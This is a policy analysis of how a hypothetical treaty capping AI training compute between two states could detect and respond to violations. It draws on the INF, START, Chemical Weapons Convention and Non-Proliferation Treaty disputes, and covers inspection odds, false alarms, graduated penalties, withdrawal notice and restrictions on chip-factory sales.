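The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, the American intelligence chief accused Russia of exploiting this exception. By his account, Russia tested its 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, so each test could look legal by itself.

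The United States first complained in 2013 that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it made the accusation public in 2014. The treaty's commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States disclosed the missile's name in late 2017 and described the suspicious tests in November 2018. It declared a material breach on 4 December 2018, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

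Accounts differ on why six years of talks failed. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) arguing the American case cited more than 30 approaches to Russian officials and six meetings of experts. Coats said Russia kept asking for information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing, but they criticise Washington for never showing Russia the proof that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical. These explanations are compatible, because revealing evidence may also reveal its sources. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so inspectors couldn't settle the matter either.

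Politics made a solution less likely. The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing remedies, and Russia may no longer have wanted the treaty. Krepon guesses that Russia's generals wanted to regain weapons that Gorbachev had given up.

A would have the same problem if a spy told it about a hidden data centre in B. The treaty could let each state visit a few sites of its choice each year without presenting evidence. A could then act without exposing the spy. The quota would have to be small, because A could also use the visits to look around military sites.

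Commissions work better when both governments want a solution, but they can also help those governments overlook something important. In 2007 Russia put several warheads on an existing type of missile and declared it a new type, although START required a new type to be substantially different. The United States chose not to call this a violation, and the START commission agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red box. Podvig and Woolf note that the change let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have.

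### An inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much faster procedure. Once inspectors arrive for a challenge inspection, the time limits described earlier allow them to finish in about eight days. But *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, which runs the convention, reports that no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. That apparently remained true in 2026. In March of that year, France and others took the milder step of formally requesting clarification, and France followed up in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

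A state that requests a challenge inspection publicly accuses another, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use the procedure when the suspect has a powerful ally. But fear of accusing a great power can't fully explain this reluctance, because Britain openly accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine in November 2026 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Britain relied on Ukraine's own investigation and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Visiting a suspected factory may do little to show who used a chemical on a battlefield. OPCW teams have also investigated in Syria, Britain and elsewhere under arrangements other than challenge inspection.

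Even if a member is willing to accuse another, inspectors might be delayed. As of May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points for inspectors, and 49 had not arranged the two-year visas that the convention requires. A and B should settle entry points and visas before their treaty takes effect.

| Dispute | Time from first complaint to outcome | Number of 90-day runs in that time | Main cause of delay |
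|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 to September 1989, when Moscow agreed to dismantle it | 25 | Moscow had little to gain by conceding |
| 9M729 missile | 2013 to August 2019, when the treaty ended | About 24 | The two sides never agreed on the facts |
| Challenge inspections | No outcome, because no state has requested one | None | Only a state can start the procedure |

### Stopping a run in time

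With the 186 evenly spaced checks from the earlier example, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding the run before it ends. But A also needs time to have the run stopped, so an alarm in the last week may come too late.

| Time from alarm to stopping the run | Last day on which an alarm is useful | Chance of an alarm by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 80 | 93% |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 86% |
| 60 days | Day 30 | 63% |
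| 80 days | Day 10 | 28% |

If the alarm came later, punishment might still deter B, but A couldn't get the weights back. Even if the run were stopped on day 80, B would have a nearly finished model in its latest checkpoint. Training it would have used about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting line of 10^26, and B could claim that its engineers had always meant to stop there.

The treaty therefore needs to define a violation that inspectors can establish early. A and B could make it a violation to leave any job above 10^25 operations off the register. B's 32,000 chips would reach that threshold after about nine days, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what B intended to do next.

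### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Under the treaty between A and B, an unexplained job could start a fixed timetable. B would have 24 hours to explain the job while the neutral data centre tested the record again. If doubt remained, B would stop the job, inspectors would visit within a week, and the treaty's three-member panel would decide by day ten.

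Suppose instead that nothing happens until A's government makes an accusation, and that an election or trade talks leave only a 25% chance that it will be willing to make one. The chance that A both finds the run and acts on it falls from 95% to 24%. B gains from cheating when that chance is below one third, so B now gains from cheating even though the inspectors are as good as before.

Permitted jobs also set off automatic triggers. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, inspectors who make 754 checks a year, or about two a day, will raise seven or eight false alarms. If each false alarm stops a job on 32,000 chips for ten days, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each stoppage costs about $15 million, and a year of them costs about $115 million.

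The second test reduces this cost. If it wrongly flags 5% of innocent jobs and correctly flags 90% of forbidden ones, false stoppages fall to about 0.4 a year and cost $6 million on average. The chance of finding the forbidden run during its 90 days falls only from 95% to 93%. On these numbers, an automatic trigger with a second test is worth having. But if both tests tend to flag the same harmless but unusual jobs, the second prevents few false stoppages.

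B might also deliberately cause false alarms until the panel stopped taking them seriously. The treaty could discourage this by treating repeated failures to explain jobs as a violation, even if each job proves harmless. Such triggers also don't cover hidden sites, so A itself would still have to name them.

### Responses agreed in advance

In the summer of 1988, five years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, American officials were still studying what an "appropriate and proportionate" response would be. The study was due that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. A and B can't afford to start that discussion after an alarm. Daley wants governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. The consequences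 for B might be:

| What has been established | What follows |
|---|---|
| B has not explained a job within 24 hours, and the second test also flags it | B stops the job and preserves its records |
| B left a job above 10^25 operations off the register | Inspectors seal the checkpoints they can find, and checks of B's chips double for a year |
| B carried out an undeclared run above 10^26 operations | B loses the use of A's models, and A may exceed the ceiling |

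The first response is easy to reverse, so B loses little if the alarm was false. The last is severe, so it should require a formal finding by the panel. If A violates the agreement, cutting off the service it provides would punish B, so A should instead lose the deposit described earlier, and B should be free to exceed the ceiling.

Accused governments also make counter-accusations. Moscow complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and later about American drones and missile launchers. Some of these complaints had technical merit, but they didn't help settle the original dispute. Each complaint between two states should have its own timetable, so that neither can delay one inquiry by demanding another.

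B's government might not know about the violation. Under China's clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A regional government might protect a valuable AI company in the same way. If B's leaders stop such a violation themselves and hand over the records, the treaty could spare them the most severe response. The treaty should require B to correct the violation without requiring an admission, because the demand for an admission helped to block talks about the 9M729 missile.

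### Notice of withdrawal

A state that wants to escape the limits can also withdraw openly. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001 before leaving in June 2002. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests. The forbidden run also takes about three months, so if B started it on the day it gave notice, the run would finish at about the time B's obligations ended.

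The run would still be a violation during those months, so the checks must continue until the last day. In the INF dispute, the United States suspended its obligations when it gave notice, and Russia soon did the same, so the six-month notice period restrained neither. North Korea gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but suspended that notice a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day to leave. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

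Once the treaty ended, B could move quickly with chips it had kept legally. If all 2 million of them worked on one training run, they would reach the ceiling of 10^27 operations in about 15 days. Linking that many chips would be hard, but half of them would still reach the ceiling in a month.

States A and B could require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, continue the checks throughout, and bar a state from leaving while the panel is investigating it. This would give the other state time to prepare. But a government that believes its survival is at stake may not wait a year, and a long notice period might encourage it to cheat secretly instead. A six-month notice period with uninterrupted checks may be more useful than a 12-month period that such a government would ignore.

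### What a departing state keeps

If B withdraws, A can stop the service, and B keeps only the answers it has already received. A can't take back weights or know-how, because B could keep running the model on its own chips and B's engineers would still know the training methods. A should therefore share weights and methods only if it could accept B having them after the treaty ends.

The public version of MIRI's draft treaty applies similar reasoning to hardware. Members may sell AI chips and the equipment for making them to each other, but not to outsiders. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment don't. According to the notes to the draft, chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for much longer. The worry is that a country might join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then withdraw.

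Suppose B buys 500,000 chips that each last four years, then leaves the agreement. Four years later, none of those chips work. If B had instead bought a factory that makes 500,000 chips a year, it would by then have 2 million working chips and could keep replacing them, provided it could maintain the machines without foreign parts.

A rule against selling the factory protects A if B leaves, but it also keeps B dependent on A's chips while B stays. B's negotiators may reasonably ask for a guaranteed supply of monitored chips in return.
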